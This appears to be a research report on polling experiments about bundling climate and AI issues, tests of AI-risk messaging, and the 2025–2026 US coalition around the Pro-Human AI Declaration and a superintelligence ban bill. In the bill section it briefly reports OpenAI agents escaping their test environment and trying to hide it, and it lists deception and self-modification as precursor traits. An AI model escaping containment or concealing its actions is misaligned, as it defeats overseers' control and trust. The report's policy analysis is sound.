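- **Economic redistribution.** One of four measures: higher taxes on households earning over $400,000, monthly cash payments, a public health insurance option, or help for unions along with unionised clean-energy jobs.
- **Social justice.** A commission to monitor how policies affected marginalised communities, a similar one for women and racial minorities, or a rule reserving a quarter of new infrastructure contracts for businesses they owned.
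- **Less regulation.** A pause on new rules from the Environmental Protection Agency.

Participants answered on a four-step scale from "strongly oppose" (0) to "strongly support" (1). None of the additions raised average support.

| What participants rated | Change in average support | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Climate policies alone | – | 0.27 |
| With infrastructure | −0.01 | 0.23 |
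| With economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| With social justice | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| With less regulation | −0.08 | 0.13 |

The fall of 0.05 for social justice is equivalent to about 15 in every 100 people moving down one step, for example from "slightly support" to "slightly oppose". Support dropped by 0.09 among people who called themselves conservative or somewhat conservative, and liberals did not offset this drop. The increase in the gap between conservatives and liberals was just short of statistical significance.

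A concession meant to win over conservatives can lower support without gaining any from them. Adding a pause on regulation narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives only because liberals liked the proposal less. Conservatives did not like it more, and people who were somewhat conservative liked it less. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to the part of a bundle they dislike than to the part they like. A research institute at the University of Colorado paid for the study.

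### Why the two studies differ

The most important difference between the studies is probably the question respondents were asked. Suppose a liberal strongly supports a clean electricity law and would like it even better with affordable housing. In a forced choice, she picks the version with housing, and the researchers record a gain. If she rates the two versions separately, she strongly supports both, and they record no change. Forced choices can therefore detect enthusiasm among people who already support a campaign. That helps when choosing between two drafts of a bill, but it does not show that either draft would win a vote.

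An example with invented numbers shows how both results could be true of the same public. Imagine 500 liberals and 500 conservatives who are asked about a climate law, first alone and then with a social programme added:

| Invented example | Support the law alone | Support the law with the addition |
|---|---|---|
| 500 liberals | 400 | 425 |
| 500 conservatives | 130 | 65 |
| **All 1,000** | **530 (53%)** | **490 (49%)** |

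The addition gains 25 liberal votes and loses 65 conservative ones, so the law no longer has a majority. Suppose the same 1,000 people then have to choose between the two versions, and 450 liberals and 100 conservatives choose the version with the addition. It wins by 55% to 45%, even though it would get fewer votes than the plain law if each were voted on separately.

The result also depends on the mix of voters. In a district with 800 liberals and 200 conservatives who react in the same proportions, support would rise from 69% to 71%. The bundle would slightly increase support where the law was already safe and defeat the law where the vote was close.

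The two teams also tested different additions. Marshall and colleagues did not include affordable housing or a job guarantee, which did best in the forced choices, and Bergquist and colleagues did not test the social-justice measures that lowered support among conservatives in the later study. The studies overlap most clearly on health insurance and unionised energy jobs, but Marshall and colleagues averaged these with cash payments and higher taxes on the rich. One measure could have raised support without affecting the average if another lowered it.

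Information about cost may have mattered too. Bergquist and colleagues told participants what each package would cost, partly to stop them from guessing. Marshall and colleagues gave no cost figures, so their participants might reasonably have assumed that a carbon tax plus monthly cash payments would cost more than a carbon tax alone, and rated it lower for that reason.

The samples differed in political balance. Judging by the published statistics, about 42% of participants in the 2019 survey were Democrats and 26% were Republicans, while the 2021 sample was half liberal and half conservative. A larger share of Democrats would make a left-wing addition look more popular overall. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Marshall and colleagues found no significant gain from redistribution even among liberals.

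The dates may also have affected the results. In summer 2019 the Green New Deal was a few months old and Donald Trump was president. By late summer 2021 Joe Biden was president and Congress was arguing over his spending plans. Participants may therefore have seen the same measures as part of a Democratic programme, even though the survey named no party. Nobody repeated either experiment in the other year, so the effect of the date is a guess.

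The studies support choosing additions carefully more than they support rejecting bundles. An addition that one party strongly dislikes is likely to lose votes in a close contest. One that both parties can accept, such as affordable housing, may make supporters more enthusiastic without driving opponents further away, though there is little evidence that it wins opponents over. Neither study tested an AI bill. Opposition to data centres has so far come from both parties, so AI campaigners might have more to lose than climate campaigners from an addition that divides the parties.

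Legislators also bundle issues for reasons that have little to do with public opinion. Marshall and colleagues mention the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which combined large investments in clean energy with provisions for oil and gas producers. The oil and gas provisions helped win over Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia. A survey might have found them unpopular, but the act could not have passed without his vote.

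### Testing messages about AI

AI groups have mostly tested which harm to mention first, a simpler question than how to combine issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the message test in which jobs and children did best and extinction worst, came from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, the campaign agency Blue State and the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on Americans, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, by picking the message most likely and the one least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition.

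Messages about jobs did better on average than messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, especially to Trump voters and the oldest participants, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. According to the abstract, extinction came last in every demographic group, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

Weapons of mass destruction can also cause a catastrophe, so the ranking does not show that people ignore catastrophes. Some of the difference may arise because a weapon is easier to picture than a system that escapes human control. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an earlier experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which stories about AI harming an identifiable person raised concern more than stories about statistical victims. But better storytelling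 may not be enough, because the theme mattered more than the style of the message in the 2025 test.

The study also tested only three messages per theme, so one weak message could lower a theme's score considerably. Mental health would have scored about average without a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality. A different set of extinction messages might also have scored higher, though probably not higher than the jobs messages.

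The paper names no funder. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Our funding*, the think tank's seed money came from two philanthropic foundations, and its main funding does not come from governments or companies. All three organisations design or support public campaigns, so they had a professional interest in finding messages that work, but no obvious interest in extinction coming last.

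#### A British trial

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a larger randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and reported it in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. They combined the answers in an index:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
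| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores are positions on a scale, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. The trial measured action as well as stated intentions, and more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

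Messages about extinction did worst in both countries, so that finding is fairly solid for short messages. The evidence about what works best is weaker. The American test did not include the environment, which came first in Britain, and the British trial did not test children's use of AI companions as a separate harm. Messages about child safety therefore did well in only one country, and neither test compared them directly with messages about environmental damage.

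Before the trial, Social Change Lab had asked donors for $52,750 to test messages and study earlier technology movements. Its request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, listed recent funders including the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Climate Emergency Fund. The list covers the group's work in general, so it does not show who paid for the trial. The Climate Emergency Fund has supported campaigns against data centres and might well welcome a finding that environmental harms move people most.

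#### Longer arguments about extinction

Both tests used material that people could read quickly, and a longer argument can have a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event that combined a talk with a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, with the largest changes among people who knew least about the subject. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

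People who attend an evening talk on existential risk are unusual, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests. But the survey shows that listeners who give the argument time can find it persuasive. Headlines alone had a smaller effect in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. A union could give its members an hour on the subject at a branch meeting, which is longer than a campaign advertisement allows.

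### What people worry about

Surveys of people's concerns rank the issues slightly differently from tests of messages. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. About 60% worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment, a gap too small to matter much to a campaigner. Among parents, 67% said they would worry if their child formed a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% said they would worry about a friendship.

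Pew Research Center (2025), which has no campaign to promote, similarly found that far more Americans expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships than to improve it.

Seismic also found that people ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance. That may have changed. In a later survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, described in Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern*, just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The two surveys used different questions, so they can't show how large any change was.

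Public opinion about AI also differs between countries. In a Swedish survey published by the think tank Futurion (2026) with Seismic, people were most pessimistic about AI's effect on disinformation and unemployment. A larger share feared that AI would increase unemployment than in the five countries of the earlier survey. But healthcare was one of the few areas where Swedes expected AI to help. A Swedish union that warned about jobs would be repeating what many members already believed, while a patients' group that attacked AI in general might have to argue with its own supporters.

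### From support to membership

Strong concern does not necessarily lead to action. In focus groups for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw their own employment as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. An online petition may do little to change that view. A union has a better chance, since its members can bargain together for a contract clause.

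Social Change Lab called the difference between worry and participation a "mobilization gap". Most people polled support stronger rules on AI, but few join a group that campaigns for them, much as few supporters of the nuclear freeze based their vote on it.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* tries to measure the gap by comparing a protest with a petition. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is not quite fair, because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest can take a day. The petition also had a single local target that a few officials could stop. A better comparison would count how many of the petition's signers came to a meeting six months later.

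The same caution applies to the petition in the British trial. Participants were already in a study about AI when they had the chance to sign. Signing took almost no effort, and nobody had to contact them again the following month. An organisation needs people who pay dues, come back after a defeat and take on dull jobs, and none of these experiments measured whether participants would do those things.

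The message that collects the most signatures may not be the one that recruits the most volunteers. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a group sends each of two messages to 10,000 people:

| Invented example | Sign the petition | Share of signers still volunteering after a year | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message about jobs | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |
| Message about extinction | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |

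The first message would do better in a message test, although the second would leave the group with twice as many volunteers. With real percentages, the result could easily be the reverse. But a theme can do badly with the general public and still bring in a few hundred very committed people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* notes that early warnings of mortal danger drew today's AI safety community to the subject, and PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose sharply when the news turned to extinction in 2026.

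Such people may be enough for a group that wants to run a small campaign or staff an office, but not for one that needs to swing an election. A group that recruits them by talking about extinction may also find it harder to fill a town hall. Some people also doubt the other approach, which is to recruit through concerns about jobs or children and hope that concern about extinction follows. One campaigner expected this to work like environmental arguments for veganism, since people who give up meat for the climate often come to accept the moral case as well. After about a year at PauseAI, the campaigner decided that the strategy was a bad idea.

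*From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests how such recruits could help even if they never worry about extinction. Public anger over chatbots and teenage suicide, for instance, could lead to independent audits, safety tests before release and legal liability, and regulators could later extend these measures to more dangerous systems. The paper acknowledges that the anger might instead produce only parental controls. Its message test cannot show which outcome is more likely, because participants chose between harms, not remedies.

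Existing members matter most to a union or a health charity. A national poll would be of limited use to a nurses' union deciding whether taking up AI would strengthen or weaken it, because most respondents are not nurses and do not belong to the union. The union could learn more by taking up the issue in a random half of its branches for a year, then comparing renewals, attendance and the number of members willing to become stewards across the two halves.

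## Unions, civil rights groups and health groups in the AI coalition of 2025 and 2026

The American coalition on AI formed within a few weeks in 2025, when unions, musicians, parents and people who feared human extinction all wanted the Senate to reject the same proposal. Few organisations test a new cause on half their branches before joining a coalition.

### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Congress had passed very few AI laws, so the ban would have left companies in many fields with no AI-specific rules.

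Each group of opponents was defending a different kind of state law. Unions wanted limits on software used to hire, monitor and dismiss workers. Musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against copying a performer's voice. Parents wanted rules for chatbots that talk to children, and AI safety groups hoped that California and New York would make developers guard against catastrophes.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, nearly divided the coalition when she and Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws that protect children and performers. The deal would have given musicians and parents less reason to fight the ban, while unions and AI safety groups would have gained almost nothing. Critics pointed out that the exceptions would not cover any law that placed an "undue" burden on AI systems, and Blackburn abandoned the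 deal after about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

That margin overstates the strength of the opposition. Cruz himself voted for removal once the ban was certain to fail. Its supporters soon tried again, but Congress declined a second time later that year. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, according to National Nurses United's *NNU on Trump executive order seeking to ban state A.I. regulation*. The union objected that patients were already "unwitting guinea pigs" for unproven AI. It could defend state laws on grounds of patient safety without taking a view on extinction.

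### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, wanted the coalition to agree on shared goals as well as what it opposed. In October 2025 it released a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. FLI then began work on a longer document.

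*“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that most of the drafting took place in a series of workshops and that a larger group met in New Orleans to ratify the result. According to the games site Attack of the Fanboy, which relays a report by The Verge, about 90 political, religious and union figures met at a Marriott hotel and did not know who else was coming until they arrived. The site dates the meeting to early January 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is dated 26 to 28 January.

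FLI released the Declaration on 4 March. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34 principles, while FLI gave the number as 33. A count of the text confirms FLI's figure:

| Theme | Principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Operators must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No government bailouts for AI companies |
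| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Developers must test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI systems |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Developers are liable for defects |

The third principle under the first theme would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute had used almost the same wording in a 2025 statement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who supported that statement, described it in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Someone who doubts that scientists will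 ever reach such a consensus could sign the same clause believing that it amounts to a permanent ban. The text also does not define how much public support would be enough.

Signing the Declaration committed organisations to very little. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the preamble itself, as its *Keep The Future Human* (2026) shows, and signatories agreed only "with the spirit" of the principles. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added that some of the liability provisions still needed elaboration. The Declaration is at the first of the four steps from a public statement to a merged organisation.

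The early supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) included the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which works on technology policy for the main US union federation. The federation itself did not appear among the endorsing organisations by May 2026. News reports that "the AFL-CIO" signed would therefore overstate the federation's support, since the institute's endorsement does not bind the federation's member unions.

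The text's principles on children match worries that teachers already had about chatbots, and its demand for labels on AI-generated content suits actors, who struck in 2023 partly over digital copies of performers. The teachers' and actors' unions endorsed the superintelligence clause along with the rest of the text, so their signatures are weak evidence that their members care about extinction.

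The full list of signatories is long and includes a record label, a translator training centre and a network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence, alongside a teachers' union with about 1.8 million members. The coalition's strength depends mostly on what a few large organisations will do, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of it.

### The Pro-Human Assembly and the objection to Bannon

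On 15 September 2026 FLI brought many of the signatories together in Washington for an all-day Pro-Human Assembly. Nearly 300 people filled a ballroom, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders spoke about AI escaping human control, and Bannon took the stage directly after him.

Other speakers had more immediate concerns. Curi (2026) reported in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* that several labour leaders would be at the event, including the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten. Weingarten wanted politicians to promise to make safety "as important as innovation", and cited as a model Microsoft's agreement with teachers' unions not to train AI on students' data. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, said that parents would not trade a good law on children's online safety for a bad AI law. Leicht had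 warned AI safety groups about partners who would refuse such trades, but Garcia's refusal makes sense from her point of view, because a rule against superintelligence would not by itself have protected her son.

Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI companies had too much power, but they agreed on little else. Sanders hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI when they met the following week. Bannon wanted to stop exchanging chips, technology and knowledge with China and to remove "all Chinese nationals" from American laboratories. A treaty would require inspectors and engineers from both countries to work together, which would be difficult if the United States had just removed Chinese researchers from its laboratories.

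Many on the left object to sharing any platform with Bannon. They argue that he uses such events to reach people who would otherwise ignore him, and that a union leader's presence makes him look like a respectable ally. His proposal on Chinese researchers makes the objection concrete for the United Auto Workers, which represents thousands of graduate student researchers, many of them from abroad. Some of its Chinese members could lose their posts under a plan like his. A civil rights group that opposes discrimination by national origin would find the alliance even harder to explain. The progressives who hesitated to join Humans First's New Jersey protest had a similar worry about that group's other aims.

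Defenders can answer that speakers at a conference don't endorse one another, and that the Senate vote of 2025 would have been impossible without conservatives. That is a good defence of working with Republican senators, who had votes to offer. It is a weaker defence of working with Bannon, who has no vote in Congress, though his audience includes people who might influence their senators. The benefit of including him depends on whether he persuades conservatives to support the coalition's demands or merely to dislike AI companies. He told the Assembly "We're not doomers", which suggests he did not expect his followers to worry about extinction.

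A union can reduce the risk by deciding in advance which joint activities it will take part in. For example, it might sign a letter on state laws that Bannon also signs, but refuse to appear on stage with him. The Declaration didn't require anyone to appear together, so the objection applies more strongly to the Assembly.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders used the Assembly to promote a bill that he and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had announced on 3 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, described the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. This description appeals both to people who fear the machines and to people who resent the owners.

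The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would combine a temporary pause with a permanent ban on any system that surpasses human cognitive ability across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Some existing systems may already meet that description, because the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment tried to hide what they had done, but a court would have to decide how much deception counts.

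The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Leading developers have exceeded that figure since about 2023. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or release new ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. Annual changes would partly address Leicht's worry that a limit on computing power would soon go out of date, although the secretary could raise the threshold under pressure from the industry.

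Systems already on the market could stay in use during the pause, and many workplace tools fall far below the threshold. If a very large system on sale turned out to discriminate, the ban on modification could prevent its developer from correcting it, unless the rules made an exception. Campaigners who work on present harms and support the bill therefore have a reason to ask for that exception.

After the pause, developers would need federal approval before releasing an advanced system. Anyone who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

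The bill goes further than the Declaration, which would let development resume under certain conditions. The Alliance for Secure AI had signed the Declaration, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, declined to endorse the bill. He told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but Congress needed a "more measured approach". A permanent ban and a conditional one may be equally strict for the next decade, so the disagreement is probably as much about the mandatory pause and the new department as about permanence.

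Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly, and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Such workers have leverage on this subject that most unions lack, because the companies need their skills. But they endorsed the bill as individuals, and a company can replace one worker who refuses a task more easily than a workforce that refuses together.

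#### The bill's progress and prospects

Sanders introduced the Senate version on 23 September 2026 and Casar the House version a day later. The Senate bill went to the commerce committee, chaired by Cruz, the main sponsor of the ban on state AI laws. The House bill went to the oversight committee. Neither had become law by early November, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

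Democrats will then control Congress. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they are preparing many bills on AI and data centres. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the agenda on the first day. Birenbaum's *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (2026) reports that Casar will again lead the Progressive Caucus and meet the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, every week. Those meetings give the sponsors access to the Speaker, but the caucus has just over 100 members, and a bill needs 218 votes in the House if every member votes.

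President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders nevertheless thinks Trump could change his mind, and told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that Trump was a good politician who "changes his mind every day".

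Sanders also told NPR that he planned several AI bills for 2027, and began with people's worries about jobs, privacy, children's mental health and democracy. With separate bills, a union could support the one on jobs without taking a position on superintelligence. But Congress could pass the more popular bills and leave the ban in committee, so people who care mainly about extinction might prefer a single bill.

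### What unions ask for in their own name

Unions' own demands concern the workplace. In spring 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, and three partners, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, sent Congress the letter *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Signatories included the AFL-CIO and unions of public employees, service workers, food workers, communications workers and screenwriters.

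| Subject | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Workers' letter |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Prohibition until safety and public support are established | Not mentioned |
| Discrimination | Not mentioned | A risk to workers from employers' use of AI |
| Privacy | Control over personal data for everyone | Workers' privacy and surveillance at work |
| State laws | Not mentioned | Federal law as a minimum that states can exceed |
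| Children | Several principles | Not mentioned |
| Liability | For developers and deployers, with criminal penalties for some executives | Not mentioned |

The two texts are compatible, but only two labour bodies, the AFT and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, had signed both by May. The differences show what each text's drafters thought essential. Unions that wrote to Congress about AI in their own name left out superintelligence, and the Declaration does not include a right to bargain over AI. Its principle on "shared prosperity" is broad enough for both a shop steward and a shareholder who favours charity to accept.

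FLI, a group formed around catastrophic risk, took up an immediate cause when it added its name to the workers' letter after the unions had submitted it. Signing took little effort, and it put FLI's name alongside that of Data & Society, a research institute that studies AI's present effects on society. The letter may therefore have done more than the Declaration to bring the "AI safety" and "AI ethics" camps together, even though it dealt only with workplace rules.

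Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, set out the federation's approach in an interview with Mueller of Semafor after its convention in June 2026. She planned to work through local labour councils to influence state legislatures, because little was happening in Washington, and to make AI a major issue in the midterm and presidential elections. She was sceptical of a proposal for AI companies to give the government shares so that the public could benefit from their profits. She preferred that workers have a say in how employers use the technology.

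This programme assumes that companies will keep developing AI and addresses who should benefit. People who think that superintelligence would kill everyone want to stop part of that development. They and the programme's supporters can agree on safety tests, but a contract that guarantees workers a share of the gains from more capable AI would give those workers some interest in making it more capable. The teachers' union already has a stake of this kind. In July 2025 the AFT announced a training academy, funded with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, that teaches its members to use the companies' products. The union can still criticise the companies, but it could lose funding if it broke with them.

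### Why the AFL-CIO would not back a data-centre moratorium

Shuler's interviewer asked whether the federation would support a moratorium on data centres. Shuler answered with one word, "No".

The building trades' interest explains much of this. Electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers earn wages while a site is under construction and need another project when it is finished. Suppose a large data centre employs 1,500 people for the two years it takes to build and 100 people afterwards. A moratorium would deprive construction workers of 3,000 person-years of work at that site alone, while most other union members would notice no difference in their pay. The work is abundant now, and building trades leaders have good reason to fear that it will stop.

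The AFL-CIO also has to hold its members together, because its member unions pay dues and can leave. The Service Employees International Union left in 2005 and rejoined in 2025. National Nurses United and the flight attendants' union, both members, supported the moratorium bill that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. A federation president who backed the moratorium could lose the building trades unions. Shuler comes from one of them, the electrical workers' union, whose members wire data centres.

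The convention debated the question and agreed on conditions: developers should pay their fair share of costs, use water and electricity carefully, employ union members, and build with the local community's support. Shuler warned that companies might otherwise move the work abroad, and concluded that "we can have both". The compromise works as long as the community wants the project. When a town votes for a moratorium, as hundreds have, the federation's position requires it to support both the town and the electricians who hoped to work there.

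In July 2026, the nurses' union National Nurses United (2026) joined a local union and community activists in North Carolina to demand a statewide moratorium on data centres, along with protection for the right of nurses and patients to make decisions about care. Few of the union's members build data centres, so it can oppose them without putting many of its members' jobs at risk.

This position also brings the nurses closer to people who fear extinction than signing the Declaration would have. The first finding in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cites warnings by experts and industry leaders about catastrophic consequences from unchecked AI. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had both said they would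 favour slowing down if others did the same. National Nurses United had not signed the Declaration by May, yet it supports a measure that would restrict AI companies more than anything the AFL-CIO has endorsed. The union can support it to protect patients and local communities, whatever its members think about superintelligence.

### Which civil rights organisations joined

The Declaration's list of signatories in May 2026 did not include the largest civil rights organisations: the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an alliance of more than 200 national groups. The Leadership Conference did sign the workers' letter, as did the National Action Network, the National Women's Law Center and the National Black Worker Center.

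A difference in content between the two documents may partly explain the groups' absence. The workers' letter warned of discrimination and praised members of Congress who had introduced civil rights bills. The Declaration has a principle on personal liberty, free speech and religious practice, but none on discrimination by race, sex or disability, which is central to civil rights work. Bannon's signature may also have put some groups off, and others may never have received an invitation. Their absence alone does not show that they rejected the clause on superintelligence or consider extinction a distraction.

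A missing signature on the Declaration is much weaker evidence of an organisation's position than the NAACP's response to Vietnam in 1967, when its board issued a public refusal and gave its reasons. An organisation may not have signed because it opposes the Declaration, because it agrees but prefers to leave the subject to others, or because its staff had no time to read it.

Some groups that work on rights and democracy did sign, including Common Cause, Protect Democracy and the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network. AI for the People also signed, and is apparently the same group working on present harms whose MacArthur Foundation grant grew in 2023. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a prominent critic of the attention given to extinction risk, signed as an individual. Her signature suggests that some critics will accept a clause on superintelligence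 if the rest of a document deals with corporate power.

Civil rights groups would probably be more likely to accept an invitation if it came with a principle against discrimination. Conservatives in the coalition might object to the wording, since American parties disagree about how to define and prove discrimination. The organisers would then learn whether the coalition's members could agree on the subject or had only avoided it.

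### Doctors and nurses

Doctors took up AI as a threat to human survival before most other health workers did. In May 2023, doctors from IPPNW, the physicians' movement against nuclear war, co-wrote an article in *BMJ Global Health* on AI as a threat to human health and existence. They described three dangers from the misuse of existing kinds of AI: control and manipulation of people, deadlier weapons with less human involvement, and the loss of work. They also argued that a self-improving AI with general intelligence could threaten humanity itself. They supported a moratorium on developing such systems and asked health workers to campaign for safe AI.

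Like the earlier medical campaign against nuclear weapons, the article called for prevention, but doctors had less expertise to offer on AI. Clinical training gives them little basis for judging whether a self-improving machine would escape control. They know more about how unemployment affects health, which may be why the article gave so much space to dangers that people could already study.

The main professional bodies have kept to medical practice. The American Medical Association's principles of November 2023 included transparency, doctors' legal liability and insurers' use of automated decisions. The American Nurses Association (2026) gathered nursing leaders in April 2026 and published their agreed findings on how AI was already affecting the profession, with guardrails to protect patients and nurses. Members of both associations hold very different political views, but almost all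 can see why a rule about AI in their own clinic would be useful.

National Nurses United had raised the same immediate problems earlier and more combatively. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Castillo (2023) told a Senate forum on AI and work in November 2023 that the union's nearly 225,000 members were already feeling the effects of AI in acute care hospitals. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, describes pickets during the New York nurses' strike in early 2026, where signs such as "Ask for a real nurse" appeared beside familiar demands for fair pay. Hospital managers could dismiss some of these warnings as self-interest because the nurses were defending their jobs as well as their patients, but nurses also see what the software does on the ward, which managers and developers often don't see.

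The health groups that signed the Declaration mostly work on mental health. They include Suicide Awareness Voices of Education and the Psychotherapy Action Network, which have an obvious interest in the principle on testing whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts in users. Doctors and psychologists can measure that harm and advise a regulator on designing the test.

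## Ways to combine the causes and what each costs

The suicide-prevention groups that signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration gave their names and a few hours of staff time, and could withdraw their names later. Organisations that work together more closely can achieve more, but they give up more control and find it harder to leave.

### What each degree of joining costs

| Degree | What partners gain | What they give up | How a partner leaves | Likeliest failure |
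|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Publicity and a wider range of names | A few staff hours and some control over their reputation | Withdraws its name | Agreement only in words |
| Coalition on one demand | More votes, money and contacts for that demand | Staff time and some say over tactics | Stops work, often after the vote | Divided effort |
| Bundled programme | Allies for a demand that might fail alone | Freedom to accept a separate offer | Withdraws its endorsement, but the bill goes on | Capture or polarisation |
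| Merged organisation | One budget, staff and membership | Independence | Members resign or the organisation splits | Capture or loss of members |

Because signing takes so little effort, organisations sometimes sign without checking who else is involved. The child-safety groups that quit an OpenAI-funded coalition had joined it this way. According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, one nonprofit leader had "a very grimy feeling" after learning who was paying. The groups could quit easily, but by then their names had made the coalition look independent. An email asking who funded it might have prevented this.

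A coalition built around one demand may take more work than its members expect. Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, compared successful and failed attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. They found that groups needed common interests, a shared way of framing the issue, and someone to keep managing conflicts between members. Managing conflicts takes staff time, which a campaign plan can easily leave out.

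In *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) call political threats one of the most powerful incentives for groups to form a coalition. This fits the 2025 fight over state AI laws and suggests that a coalition formed in response to a threat may weaken once the threat passes.

A literature review from the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) concluded that loosely affiliated groups may need less shared ideology than groups that work together constantly. A nurses' union and a conservative parents' group could lobby the same senator for the same clause, but would probably find it harder to run an office together. Each would also want some of the credit. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners* describes how social justice groups that invest in partnerships still have to protect their own records and reputations, because they depend on donors and paying members.

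A bundled programme makes partners depend on each other much more. Transformer reports that under the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data-centre bill, construction could not resume until Congress had made AI safe, shared out its economic gains and stopped it from raising utility bills. Someone who cares only about electricity prices would have to wait for Congress to settle the other questions too.

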